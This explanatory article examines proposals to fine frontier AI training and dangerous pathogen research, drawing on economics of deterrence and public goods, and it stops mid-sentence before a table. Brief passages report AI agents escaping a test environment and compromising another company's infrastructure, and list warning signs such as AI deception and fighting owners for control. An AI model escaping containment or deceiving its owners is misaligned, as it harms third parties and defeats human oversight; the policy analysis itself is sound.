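# Fines and other economic penalties as a global deterrent to dangerous research

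## The proposal and the argument for it

Fines for dangerous research are a proposed way to slow the development of technologies that could cause a catastrophe. Research counts as dangerous here if its results or accidents could cause catastrophic harm to people outside the project. In the simplest version, a state fines anyone who advances such research and pays the money to whoever exposes them. Supporters want the fine to be ruinous and to reach researchers in any country.

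Extinction Bounties, a pseudonymous website, develops the idea at length. Its proposal would impose huge fines for acts such as training a new frontier AI model (one at or near the highest level of capability) or trying to develop a "superbug" in a laboratory. Anyone in the world could earn the fine by giving evidence that leads to a conviction.

Extinction Bounties' *The Hook* illustrates the mechanism with litter. In its example, dropping a candy wrapper on the pavement carries a 1,000-dollar fine, which goes to the first person who reports it. Security guards then have a reason to review their footage, and strangers put up 50-dollar cameras because one catch pays for the camera many times over. Most people know this and don't litter.

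The fine penalizes dangerous research itself, whether or not it has caused harm. Under ordinary liability, a court orders compensation after somebody has been harmed. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) explains that compensation fails in the worst cases because either the award would bankrupt whoever owed it or the disaster would leave no working legal system to collect it. A fine on the research can be imposed before any disaster, while courts still function and the defendant can still pay.

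### Why AI and pathogens are the usual examples

In both frontier AI and pathogen research, a fairly small group of people does the work, and an accident could harm a very large number of others.

Extinction Bounties' *The Goal* uses AI as its default case because experts its authors respect rank it as the greatest near-term threat from any new technology. The paper also says AI projects are hard to hide, since training a powerful model takes a lot of specialised hardware and many skilled people. AI has already harmed outsiders, although the harm has so far been far from catastrophic. LawAI (2026) noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents in the weeks before 24 August 2026. In one, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and compromised the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face.

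The pathogen case centers on gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. On 20 July 2026 the White House science office approved a new federal policy on such work, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) from ASPR, the preparedness arm of the US health department. The policy bans federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research, as NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* explains. The proposal discussed here goes further and would fine people who use other funding to do such research.

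### Some economic terms

The argument for the fine starts from the idea of an externality, which is a cost or benefit of an activity to people who take no part in it. A man who burns wet leaves to tidy his garden dirties his neighbours' laundry with smoke, and he lights more fires than he would if he had to pay for the washing. Extinction Bounties applies the same reasoning to AI, where the developer collects the revenue from a stronger model but everyone shares the risk that it goes badly wrong.

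A fine is a payment that the state imposes for breaking a rule, such as running a red light. It differs from a tax, which applies to permitted acts such as buying petrol.

Deterrence means preventing an act through the prospect of punishment. Extinction Bounties' *The Gist* takes its account of deterrence from the economist Gary Becker, who argued that people hold back from crime when the punishment they expect outweighs the reward. Two things determine what they expect, the size of the penalty and the chance of suffering it:

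expected penalty = fine × probability of having to pay it

A driver might have to choose between paying 8 dollars for a car park and parking illegally on a yellow line. If the fine is 60 dollars and wardens catch one offender in ten, the expected penalty is 6 dollars, so a driver who cares only about money will risk the fine. Raising the fine to 100 dollars would raise the expected penalty to 10 dollars, making the car park cheaper. Doubling the number of wardens so that they catch one offender in five would also make the car park cheaper, because the expected penalty would rise to 12 dollars.

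The argument uses the concept of a public good because of the properties of knowledge. A good is non-excludable if people cannot be kept from using it once it exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a streetlight. If Bob pays for one, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting. A public good is non-excludable, and one person can also use it without leaving less for others, as when Sally walks home under the streetlight without reducing the light available to Bob.

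This leads to free riding. Sally knows she will have the light whether or not she contributes, so she lets Bob pay for it. If every household on the street reasons the same way, nobody buys the lamp.

### From criminal law to AI

The proposal began as a plan for policing ordinary crime. In January 2018 the economist Robin Hanson published *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, a blog post that called for private parties to take over detecting, prosecuting and punishing crimes. Fines would replace prison for almost everything, compulsory insurance would guarantee that offenders could pay, and competing bounty hunters would earn a reward for each conviction. One of Hanson's aims was to end the silence that protects corrupt police officers, since any rival could profit by exposing them. In a May 2019 follow-up, *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, Hanson called the system "fine-insured bounty".

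Hanson claimed little originality, and Extinction Bounties' *Intellectual History of Fine-Insured Bounties* traces the parts of his proposal to earlier economists. Becker argued in 1968 that fines are a cheap punishment because they move money from one person to another, whereas prisons use it up. In 1974 Becker and George Stigler suggested paying law enforcers out of the fines they collect. In 1986 Steven Shavell discussed compulsory insurance as one remedy for the problem of people too poor to pay for the harm they do.

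Hanson's scheme is not enough to establish a fine on research, because his post covers how to catch and punish offenders and deliberately leaves aside which acts should be crimes. Training a large AI model is not a crime in itself, as theft is, so anyone who wants bounty hunters to pursue AI laboratories must first create the offence and define where it begins. Extinction Bounties proposes leaving existing models alone and probably fining the training of more powerful ones, but says the exact boundary can stay "a little fuzzy". That is odd, because a laboratory that crossed the boundary would be bankrupted.

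A short essay on the discussion forum LessWrong extended the idea from crime to AI in 2022 (the site's own history gives the year as 2023). It imagined the state of Arkansas fining anyone who tried to advance AI 1,000 dollars and giving the money to whoever reported them. Its author expected the fine to deter people of modest means. Large teams would be especially vulnerable because one disloyal member could report all the others and collect 1,000 dollars for each. The author was half joking and thought the fine should be much higher. A longer post on the idea followed in 2025; its author says an AI drafted it.

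*Extinction Bounties* was written at about the same time, and some of its pages are still marked as unfinished. It limits Hanson's scheme to a handful of risks that could end civilisation. It argues that the full version is too harsh for everyday life, where it sometimes helps to give a warning or overlook an offence. It also expects a narrow rule to spread more easily between countries, because a country could adopt it without rewriting the rest of its criminal law. In *Next Steps*, it calls the scheme "still a radical idea" and asks for small trials before anyone applies it to AI.

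Hanson's own proposal for AI is different. *Foom Liability* concerns "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly and escapes control. Hanson would make the owners of AI systems pay extra damages for smaller accidents that resemble the start of such a scenario, by the formula

D = (M + H) × Fᴺ

D is what the owner owes, H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed amount above zero, F is a multiplier above one, and N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include intentional deception and an AI system fighting its owners for control. If F were 2 and three signs were present, the owner would owe eight times the sum of M and H. The rule would add no charge for research that harms nobody, so developers could continue as long as they avoid near misses. Hanson quotes a response from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent believer in the foom scenario,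 who could see the rule helping "if this liability regime were enforced worldwide", a condition that also applies to fines on research.

### The argument in six premises

Extinction Bounties tries to meet that condition in *The "you can't stop progress" fallacy*. The fallacy of the title is the belief that technology will advance whatever anyone does, so that resisting any part of it is pointless. The reply comes down to six premises:

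1. Research has to be done by someone.
2. If research costs more, people do less of it.
3. Knowledge is non-excludable in the long run.
4. A cost that applies globally avoids the problem in premise 3.
5. A state can impose such a cost without international cooperation.
6. If research does not slow enough, the state can raise the fine until it does.

If all six hold, a sufficiently determined state can slow a dangerous line of research across the whole world.

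The first two premises rest on a thought experiment about cancer research. If an American president cut all federal funding for oncology, the work would become more expensive for everyone still doing it, and progress would slow. Requiring oncologists to post bail before they could work would slow it further. Other sciences would hardly be affected, because lymphoma specialists seldom work with theoretical physicists. The authors conclude that a government can slow one branch of science while letting the rest grow, much as it already does when it decides which grants to fund.

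The example is persuasive about American oncology. It is weaker evidence about oncology worldwide, because a laboratory abroad could hire the Americans who lost their grants. It also concerns a field that depends heavily on public money. A company that expects large profits from its research may accept a cost that would close a university department.

Premise 3 is a concession to the other side. Suppose the lymphoma specialist finds a treatment that works 95 per cent of the time and tries to keep it secret. Sooner or later somebody will leak it, or another researcher will find it independently and publish. Extinction Bounties suggests that this may be the real source of fatalism about technology, since a scientist who gives up a dangerous project can always say that someone else will finish it.

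The answer in premise 4 is to make the project expensive for that someone else as well. A global fine would not slow the spread of a discovery once somebody had made it, but fewer people in any country would set out to make it. This reasoning is sound, but it depends on the fine applying globally. If only most countries impose it, someone in one of the others can still finish the project.

Premise 6 concerns the size of the fines. Extinction Bounties would "ratchet up" the fines whenever research continues too fast, and its *How large should an extinction bounty be?* adds that informers could claim a new fine for each further day of work. Hanson's *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* instead sets the fine at the estimated social harm of one more offence, adjusted for the chance of catching the offender and the costs of enforcement. An offender who gained more than that could, in principle, pay and carry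 on. Extinction Bounties sets no such limit, because it measures success by how much the research slows.

However, a higher fine cannot make up for a failure of premise 5. If a state cannot collect the fine, ten million dollars deters no better than ten thousand. Only researchers within the state's reach would feel the increase, and it would give them a stronger reason to leave.

### Whether one state is enough

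The source is inconsistent on premise 5. The essay on the fallacy says that "you do not actually need international cooperation to enforce this", though cooperation would make enforcement easier and would probably come in its own time. Extinction Bounties' *Making It Global* says that the bounties "depend on some limited level of international cooperation", and warns that if only one or two countries adopt the fines, risky projects can move to countries that would welcome them.

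The same essay ranks the ways of reaching those countries. A treaty comes first, then a coalition of willing states, and last a single superpower that fines foreigners who do business with its citizens. Even for the superpower, the essay claims only coverage of "a substantial portion of the AI ecosystem".

Perhaps they mean that one state can start alone and others will follow. That would remove the contradiction, but premise 5 would then be a forecast of how other governments will behave, and the argument would still need cooperation later. If they mean instead that one state will always be enough, then a substantial portion is too little. They say a single AI project could end humanity, so the projects outside the superpower's reach matter most.

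It is easier to believe a weaker version of the premise, that one powerful state can raise the cost of dangerous research in much of the world. Together with the other premises, this version gives reason to hope that penalties would delay the research for as long as countries outside the system lack the people and equipment to catch up.

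## Two kinds of non-excludability: knowledge that spreads and safety that everyone shares

Safety is non-excludable, just as knowledge is. Stopping research that could start a pandemic makes everyone on Earth safer, including people who did nothing to help. The two kinds of non-excludability cause different problems, and fines deal with one much better than the other.

Under Premise 3, a scientist who gives up a dangerous project may only be leaving it to somebody else. This is the replacement problem. There is also a free-riding problem. If a government closes every laboratory in the country that makes viruses more dangerous, its citizens are safer, but so are people in neighbouring countries, which have given up nothing. Every government would therefore rather benefit from another country's closures than close its own laboratories.

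Replacement discourages people who would like to hold back. Free riding tempts people who would like everybody else to hold back.

The two are easy to confuse. In 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. In *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem*, the philosopher Tim Juvshik warned that companies could ignore such a pause to get ahead of their rivals, and would also benefit from the safer AI that resulted. Getting ahead in this way is replacement, because the research continues without those who paused, while benefiting from their caution is free riding.

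### Whether somebody else would have done it

Some history supports fatalists about technology. Newton and Leibniz each worked out calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for patents on the telephone at nearly the same time. Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, called such cases "multiples" and thought there were thousands of them. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on Merton's work, quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" and gives the example of Henry Cavendish, who died without making many of his discoveries known, so other people made them again.

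But Merton wrote that if funders kept reducing the number of people working on a problem, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval". Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed, so nobody can say how many people it takes to make a solution likely within a given time.

He meant this as a warning. Many funders wanted to avoid paying two teams for the same work, and he feared they would end up with no solution at all. But the passage can also serve as advice to anyone who wants to delay a discovery.

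Lists of famous independent discoveries don't show how common they are, because nobody lists the discoveries that only one person made. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects attempts to measure the rate. Structural biologists deposit almost every protein model in one database, and its records show that more than one team worked independently on 2.9 per cent of proteins. Patents overlap even less. The US patent office decided 1,329 disputes between rival inventors from 1998 to 2014, about 0.02 per cent of the successful applications from roughly that period.

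Clancy then applied these rates to an abandoned idea. If the chance that someone else publishes it is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is between 54 and 67 per cent. Gaps this long do occur. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When the Cold War ended, it turned out that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on similar problems.

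So "someone else will do it" is a poor prediction about most research, but a better one about research that everybody can see is important. Promising problems attract more scientists, and the most popular group of proteins in the database drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy calculates that if an important idea has a 10 per cent chance of publication each year, the chance that it stays unpublished for 20 years drops to 12 per cent.

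Frontier AI is surely among the important ideas, since every developer knows that a more capable model would be valuable. Pathogen research is harder to classify. A particular way to make a virus more dangerous might interest only a handful of specialists, and if so, one virologist's restraint could matter for decades.

### Ten laboratories

If ten laboratories are trying to make the same dangerous discovery, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in any year, the chance that all ten fail that year is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 40 per cent. If that chance stays the same every year, the average wait for the first success is 1/0.40, or about 2.5 years.

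If the director of one laboratory closes it, the yearly chance falls to 37 per cent and the average wait grows by about eleven weeks. The director might decide that so small a benefit doesn't justify closing.

A fine can do more because it also affects the other nine directors. The table compares a few possible results.

| What happens | Chance of the discovery each year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
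| All ten carry on at 5% | 40% | 2.5 years |
| Six stop and four carry on at 5% | 19% | 5.4 years |
| All ten fall to 1% | 10% | 10.5 years |
| Nine fall to 1% and one carries on at 5% | 13% | 7.6 years |

Extinction Bounties aims for the case where all ten laboratories fall to 1 per cent. None of them closes, yet the wait is almost twice as long as when six do. This is partly because cutting every laboratory by four-fifths removes more research than closing six of the ten. If the fine only brought all ten down to 2 per cent, the wait would be about 5.5 years, practically the same as when six close.

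The main advantage of a universal cost is that research cannot avoid it by moving abroad. If the six closed laboratories reopen abroad at full strength, the yearly chance returns to 40 per cent and the delay disappears. If only three reopen, the chance is 30 per cent and the average wait is 3.3 years. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues call this kind of move "regulatory flight" in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*.

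One exempt laboratory shortens the average wait by about three years even if no others join it. The wait could shrink much further if its country welcomes the others. If five of the nine penalised laboratories moved there and each returned to a 5 per cent yearly chance, the overall yearly chance would rise to 29 per cent and the average wait would fall to 3.4 years.

Real laboratories read each other's papers, so a fine that slowed nine of them would probably slow the tenth as well. The First World War offers a rough comparison. Clancy describes research finding that, after the war began, the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent and the two sides drifted towards different subjects. A laboratory that loses contact with the rest of its field might similarly drift away from the dangerous discovery.

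Each laboratory's yearly chance of making the discovery may also rise as other people fill in the knowledge around it. If that chance doubled every two years, a laboratory whose chance the fine had cut from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would be back at 5 per cent in less than five years, unless the fine rose too.

A fine only delays a discovery, because even if the yearly chance of someone making it never changes, someone eventually will. At 10 per cent a year, the chance that somebody makes it within 20 years is about 88 per cent.

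### Who pays for the fine

Penalizing every laboratory solves the replacement problem, but governments have to impose the penalties. A government that fines its own laboratories must pay investigators and judges, and it may lose tax revenue and some of its best scientists. People in other countries benefit from the delay without bearing these expenses or losses, so the free-riding problem now arises between states instead of between laboratories.

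Within a country, the state can use force against free riders, and Thomas Hobbes justified the state on these grounds. Michael Taylor explains in *Introduction to ‘The Possibility of Cooperation’* that Hobbes thought everyone would prefer peace to a war of all against all, but that nobody would have a reason to hold back without a state to keep order.

The economist Scott Barrett points out in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that a government can jail people who dodge taxes or the draft, but no higher authority can do the same to states. A country that dislikes a treaty can decline to join it.

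Sometimes one country will supply a public good anyway. Barrett gives a condition for goods that the world either gets or doesn't get, such as a new vaccine. Let C be the cost of the good and B₁ the benefit to the country that gains most from it. If B₁ is greater than C, that country comes out ahead even if nobody else contributes. Barrett's example is the polio vaccine, which was worth the cost to the United States alone. The difficult cases are those in which

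B₁ < C < B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ

where the sum on the right is the benefit to all n countries. The good is worth having, but no country gains enough to pay for it alone.

Suppose that enforcing the fine everywhere would cost 50 billion dollars a year, and that the delay is worth 60 billion to the United States and 40 billion to everyone else. The United States should go ahead by itself. If enforcement cost 80 billion, the United States would lose 20 billion by acting alone, although the world as a whole would gain 20 billion. In practice, a country can also choose how much delay to pay for, so the United States might enforce the fine only until another month of delay was no longer worth the money to Americans.

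Premise 5, that one state can impose the cost without international cooperation, is partly a bet that B₁ is greater than C. One estimate gives the bet some support. In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh cited the economist Charles Jones's estimate of how much a society should spend to make an AI catastrophe less likely. Jones's baseline figure is above 8 per cent of GDP a year, even if people care nothing for future generations. An agency that fines laboratories would need less than that.

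Money may not be the main constraint, though. Jones's estimate applies to spending that reduces the risk, and a state that cannot reach foreign laboratories could spend heavily at home with little effect. Blomquist and colleagues add that great powers might supply AI safety out of self-interest, but could also worsen the race between them if they act without consulting each other.

People seem to find it easier to agree on restraint than on penalties. *Learning from regulatory failure* reports an experiment in which groups managed a shared pool of resources. While 96 per cent of the groups made a conservation agreement, only a third set up any way to enforce it, and more than half decided against penalties. Groups with enforcement did better, with a median result of about 398 tokens, compared with 358 for groups without it. Governments have more experience of punishing people than these players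 did, but they would be punishing powerful companies or one another, which is harder than taking a few tokens from another player.

In slides on climate agreements, Barrett (2016) called the international system "very good at coordination" and "very bad at enforcement". A worldwide fine needs a lot of enforcement.

### What kind of public good is restraint?

Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, sorts global public goods by whose effort counts. Jonathan Anomaly (2009), in *Why Cooperate?*, a review of the book, describes an example of each type:

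- **Total effort:** Slowing climate change depends on what most countries do together. Monaco emits too little to matter much.
- **Best effort:** Diverting an asteroid takes one country with a missile system that works.
- **Weakest link:** Eradicating polio takes every country, because the disease survives if a single one fails.

Restraint doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, and Barrett gives it a separate chapter. Which type applies depends on whether the goal is to prevent a discovery or only postpone it.

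A dangerous discovery is a matter of best effort, since only one laboratory has to make it for the knowledge to spread to everybody. Permanent restraint is a weakest-link good because it would require every laboratory to hold back. Delay is closer to a total-effort good. With ten equal laboratories, the wait depends almost entirely on the sum of their yearly chances of making the discovery, so lowering one laboratory's chance delays it as much as lowering another's by the same amount.

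Laboratories seldom have equal chances of success. Suppose that one of the ten has a 50 per cent chance each year and the other nine have 5 per cent each. The average wait for the first success is then about 1.5 years. Cutting the nine to 1 per cent each extends it only to 1.8 years, whereas cutting the leader to 1 per cent instead extends it to 2.7. A state that hosts the leading laboratory can therefore delay success a fair amount by itself, provided that the laboratory does not move, but a state that hosts the other nine can delay it very little.

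Blomquist and colleagues suggest that in AI safety, shared standards depend on everyone's combined effort, while basic monitoring is a weakest-link good because unsafe development in one country could endanger all the others. They class breakthroughs in making AI reliable as best-effort goods because one team's success could benefit everybody.

The weakest link may have good intentions. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered people who care only about the common good and can each take some important step alone. They showed that if everyone follows their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. If ten directors each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a project was safe, there would be a 65 per cent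 chance that at least one of them went ahead. A fine might stop such a director, but an appeal to conscience won't, because the director already believes the project is safe.

Another view is that risks to human survival are better seen as a commons problem. A commons is open to everyone, like a public good, but people can use it up. Each boat in an ocean fishery leaves fewer fish for the others. Dangerous research uses up some of the risk the world can tolerate, so one laboratory's reckless experiment leaves less room for other laboratories' experiments.

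The comparison with overfishing suits a fine rather well, because a common cure for overfishing is to charge for access or restrict it. It also puts the blame on the few people who create the risk, rather than on everyone who fails to pay for safety. The comparison is still a bit strained, because safety is not used up when one person benefits from it. Fishermen can also usually agree that the fish are disappearing, while AI developers disagree about whether the danger is real, which makes it harder to agree on a penalty.

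The choice of word matters little. In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods chapter, Barrett writes that the similarities between the two problems probably matter more than the differences. A government can license boats in its own waters, but international law does not let it exclude other countries from the high seas, so free riding damages high-seas fisheries just as it does a public good.

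A more serious objection is that restraint may not be good for everyone. Barrett's book treats international bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods. Anomaly replied that many people may have no opinion about these techniques, and that the idea of a public good is useful because it picks out things everybody can recognise as beneficial. This reply also has some force against a fine on AI, because a patient waiting for a drug that a better model might help find could reasonably regard the delay as a harm. It has less force against a fine on making a virus more contagious, since hardly anyone wants to catch such a virus.

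### When delay is worth having

In his Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh treats the chance of extinction as rising with the stock of dangerous capability and falling with the stock of defences. A fine slows the growth of capability, so it helps most if somebody builds defences in the meantime.

Suppose the ten laboratories' discovery would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it came on schedule, and each extra year of preparation lowers that chance by one percentage point. Pushing all ten down to 1 per cent delays the discovery by about eight years, which would lower the chance to 12 per cent if people spent that time preparing. If nobody prepared, the chance would stay at 20 per cent. The danger would still arrive eight years later, but so would any benefits of the discovery.

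Governments can prepare for pathogens by improving disease surveillance and stocking protective equipment, without making any virus more dangerous. In AI, safety work is harder to separate from dangerous research because some of it needs advanced models. Blomquist and colleagues think developers can separate testing procedures and shutdown mechanisms from work that makes AI more capable. They are less hopeful about separating research on aligning advanced systems with human aims or supervising them as they improve. A fine on training new models would leave people free to study existing ones, but it could delay research that depends on stronger models.

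It also matters which laboratory makes the discovery first. When all ten have the same chance, each has one chance in ten of being first. If nine obey the rules and their chance of discovery falls to 1 per cent a year, the one that continues at 5 per cent has better than one chance in three. If that laboratory is also the most careless, the rules will have delayed the discovery by five years but made the most careless laboratory more likely to make it first.

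## Whether higher costs reduce research or move it

The ten-laboratory example assumed that the fine cut each laboratory's yearly chance of success from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. That assumption rests on premise 2, that people do less research when it costs more. The premise is hard to test because people can respond to a new cost in ways other than stopping.

Suppose a country has 100 people working on a dangerous virus and starts to fine them. A year later, 40 still do the work there, 45 have moved the project to a university abroad, and 15 have stopped. National figures would show a 60 per cent fall, but only 15 fewer people do the work worldwide, because the other 45 relocated. If those 15 now study a harmless virus, the fine has redirected their work, and the public is as safe as if they had retired.

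Economists express the response to a cost as an elasticity:

elasticity = percentage change in research ÷ percentage change in its cost

If the elasticity is −2, a 1 per cent rise in cost reduces research by 2 per cent. If most of the work moves to other countries, the elasticity can be large for a single country but close to zero for the world.

### Tax credits in American states

Minnesota introduced a tax credit for company research in 1982, and 32 states had one by 2006. A credit makes research cheaper, so it works roughly like a fine in reverse. Wilson (2009), in *Beggar Thy Neighbor?*, used changes in these credits and in state company taxes between 1981 and 2004 to estimate how much research spending in each state depended on costs there and how much on costs in other states.

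In the long run, a 1 per cent rise in a state's own research cost reduced its research by about 2.5 per cent, while a 1 per cent rise in other states' costs increased the state's research by slightly more. Nearly all the research a state gained from a credit came from other states, and the national total hardly changed. The results were similar whether Wilson gave more weight to nearby states or to states with similar industries.

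This is strong evidence of relocation, but it also raises a doubt about a universal fine. If the two effects cancel out, raising the cost in every state at once should leave the total amount of research about where it was. The proposal depends on a universal cost increase reducing that total.

This doubt doesn't settle the question, because the estimate of the combined effect has a wide margin of error. The data are compatible with a 1 per cent rise in every state's cost reducing national research by 0.4 per cent or increasing it by 0.9 per cent. Earlier studies that Wilson cites, which used figures for whole firms, industries or countries, generally found that a 1 per cent rise in cost reduced research by 1 per cent or more. Those studies may have counted some research that moved abroad as research that stopped. Wilson thought large multinationals could probably move research between countries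 fairly easily, but he had no data on this.

The state credits were also small. The federal credit was worth 13 per cent of eligible spending after tax, and the average state credit was worth about half that. A company can respond to a difference of 6 or 7 per cent by expanding its laboratory in one state instead of another, without cancelling any research.

Higher costs can push researchers, as well as research budgets, to other countries. Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2016), in *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*, found that the most successful inventors consider top tax rates when they choose a country. Those living abroad respond much more than those still in their home country. A government that fines research might therefore lose its foreign researchers first.

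Some of those who leave also do less research. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) followed people in American laboratories that relied on a single major federal health grant. When the money was interrupted, staff became more likely to leave the country, and they published less. Here a higher cost seems to have both moved and reduced research.

### Switching to another subject

The car industry is a well-known case of higher costs redirecting research. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, compared the patents of firms that faced different fuel prices. Firms that faced higher prices patented more clean technology, such as electric and hybrid engines, and less technology for ordinary combustion engines. But firms with a long record in combustion engines tended to keep working on them.

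The European Union's carbon market had a different effect. It makes power stations and factories hold a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, found that companies covered by the market patented more low-carbon technology than similar companies outside it, and found no sign that they patented less of anything else. This suggests that a cost can increase research into alternatives without reducing other research.

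In both cases the cost fell on burning fuel, not on research. Carmakers could study combustion engines at no extra cost, and they shifted their research only because they expected customers to want something else. A fine on research is more direct, so it might have a larger effect on the research it targets, but it would do less to create a market for a substitute.

Scientists can also change research topics under political pressure. *Science under Threat?* (2026) compared American economists with British ones after the US government turned against certain topics in 2025. American output on gender, race and the environment fell more than output on other subjects. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so chance may explain it.

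For AI, the effect depends largely on what becomes more expensive. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, favour taxing the tokens (small pieces of text) that a model processes when customers use a finished product. They rate this tax's risk to innovation as low and that of a tax on computing operations as high, though these ratings are judgements, not measurements. They want to raise revenue without holding back development, so anyone who wants to slow development should prefer the tax on computing operations.

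Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, expect a tax on energy or water to encourage companies to train models more efficiently. This would help people who live near data centres, but it might not prevent more capable models, because a company that learns to build the same model with half the computation can do the dangerous research for less money.

### American limits on stem-cell research

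In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into many kinds of tissue. Scientists could spend federal money only on cell lines that already existed. They could still use private or state money for new lines, but had to do that work in a separate laboratory. The policy resembles the thought experiment about cancer research behind premise 2, because it made one branch of biology more expensive without raising the cost of related branches.

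Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured how the restriction affected American research. They counted the later papers, from the United States and elsewhere, that cited 16 early papers on embryonic stem cells. They did the same for 51 early papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes that was about equally new and that the restriction didn't affect. They used the second count to estimate how American stem cell research would have developed without the restriction.

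American stem-cell research fell 35 to 40 per cent short of that level. The shortfall was 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003 and 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was too small to distinguish from chance.

The richest institutions recovered best. Output at the top 25 universities fell by about a third on average but had almost fully recovered by the end of the period, while other American institutions made up only part of the loss. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Output from teams that included foreign scientists fell significantly only in 2001.

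Much of the decline in 2001 must have come before the policy could have had any effect, since Bush announced it in August and papers take months to appear. Furman and colleagues suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election had already discouraged scientists. The threat of fines alone might therefore slow research for a while.

*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) counted papers up to 2010 and found no significant overall decline. Americans contributed to 34 per cent of embryonic stem-cell papers, compared with 31 per cent of papers on other stem cells and 34 per cent of those on RNA interference. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because only 42 of the 1,847 embryonic stem-cell papers appeared in the field's first five years, so a slump in that period barely affects the total.

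The policy did move research. Several states began funding it from 2005, and California came to account for 30 per cent of American papers, while output declined in states that offered no money. Almost 30 per cent of the American papers had a foreign co-author, and the Americans strongly favoured partners from countries with permissive laws. Vakili and colleagues also cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people described American reluctance as an opportunity for their own countries. A restriction can encourage new competitors in other countries as well as send existing researchers abroad.

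Other countries went further than the United States. Vakili and colleagues classed ten of them, including Germany, France and Japan, as restrictive. Such countries typically made at least some of the research illegal, a barrier that donors can't remove by replacing lost grants. Together, the ten produced only 11 per cent of papers on embryonic stem cells, compared with 28 per cent of those on other stem cells.

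The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence for fines. Countries that restricted the research may already have been less enthusiastic about it. And because shares always add up to 100 per cent, a fall in one group's share means a rise in another's, whatever happens to the total. The figures are equally consistent with the restrictions having prevented hundreds of papers and with scientists in Israel and Singapore having written them instead.

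### The pause on pathogen research

On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The National Institutes of Health first identified 18 projects that might qualify. The government halted contract work but asked scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily (U.S. Government, 2014). The head of a funding agency could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security.

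Officials expected the review behind the pause to take 12 months, but it took more than three years. NIH ended the pause on 19 December 2017 with its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

The episode shows that a government can pause its own funding for a small group of experiments without stopping the rest of virology. It is poor evidence about penalties, because nobody had to pay one. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that American policies of this kind have applied only to research that the government funds. The count of 18 projects also doesn't show whether their scientists gave up, found other funding or waited. With so few projects, even a complete halt would be hard to see in publication statistics.

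In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers voluntarily agreed to pause work on making the H5N1 bird flu virus more transmissible. The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. Epstein writes that before it ended, three leading researchers called for work to resume, arguing that some countries had met the conditions for restarting and others were close. Once the research could restart in some countries, scientists in others had less reason to wait.

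### An experimental race

The evidence so far concerns people who could stop without losing large profits to a rival. An AI company may believe that the first to build a much more capable system will take most of the profits. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied a simple version of this situation by having 340 people play an online game in pairs.

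Each player ran a technology company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid better, earning 2.4 units instead of 1 if the rival played Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival played Unsafe. After the fifth round, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round. The player who had gone furthest when it ended won 100 units, or shared them in a tie.

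A winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, for a winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round, and proportionally lower for one who had chosen it less often.

Players chose Unsafe often in every group, about equally often at 60 and 90 per cent and somewhat more at 10 per cent. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60.

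The rival's behaviour seemed to matter more. People were more likely to play Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, and those who were behind generally took more risks than those in front. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need a new experiment to confirm them.

A high risk of losing all their earnings did not stop people, and such a loss is rather like a fine that bankrupts a company. This seems to weaken the case for fines, but the game's payoffs explain part of the result. The table gives the average winnings in a nine-round game with a 90 per cent maximum, against a rival who always plays Safe.

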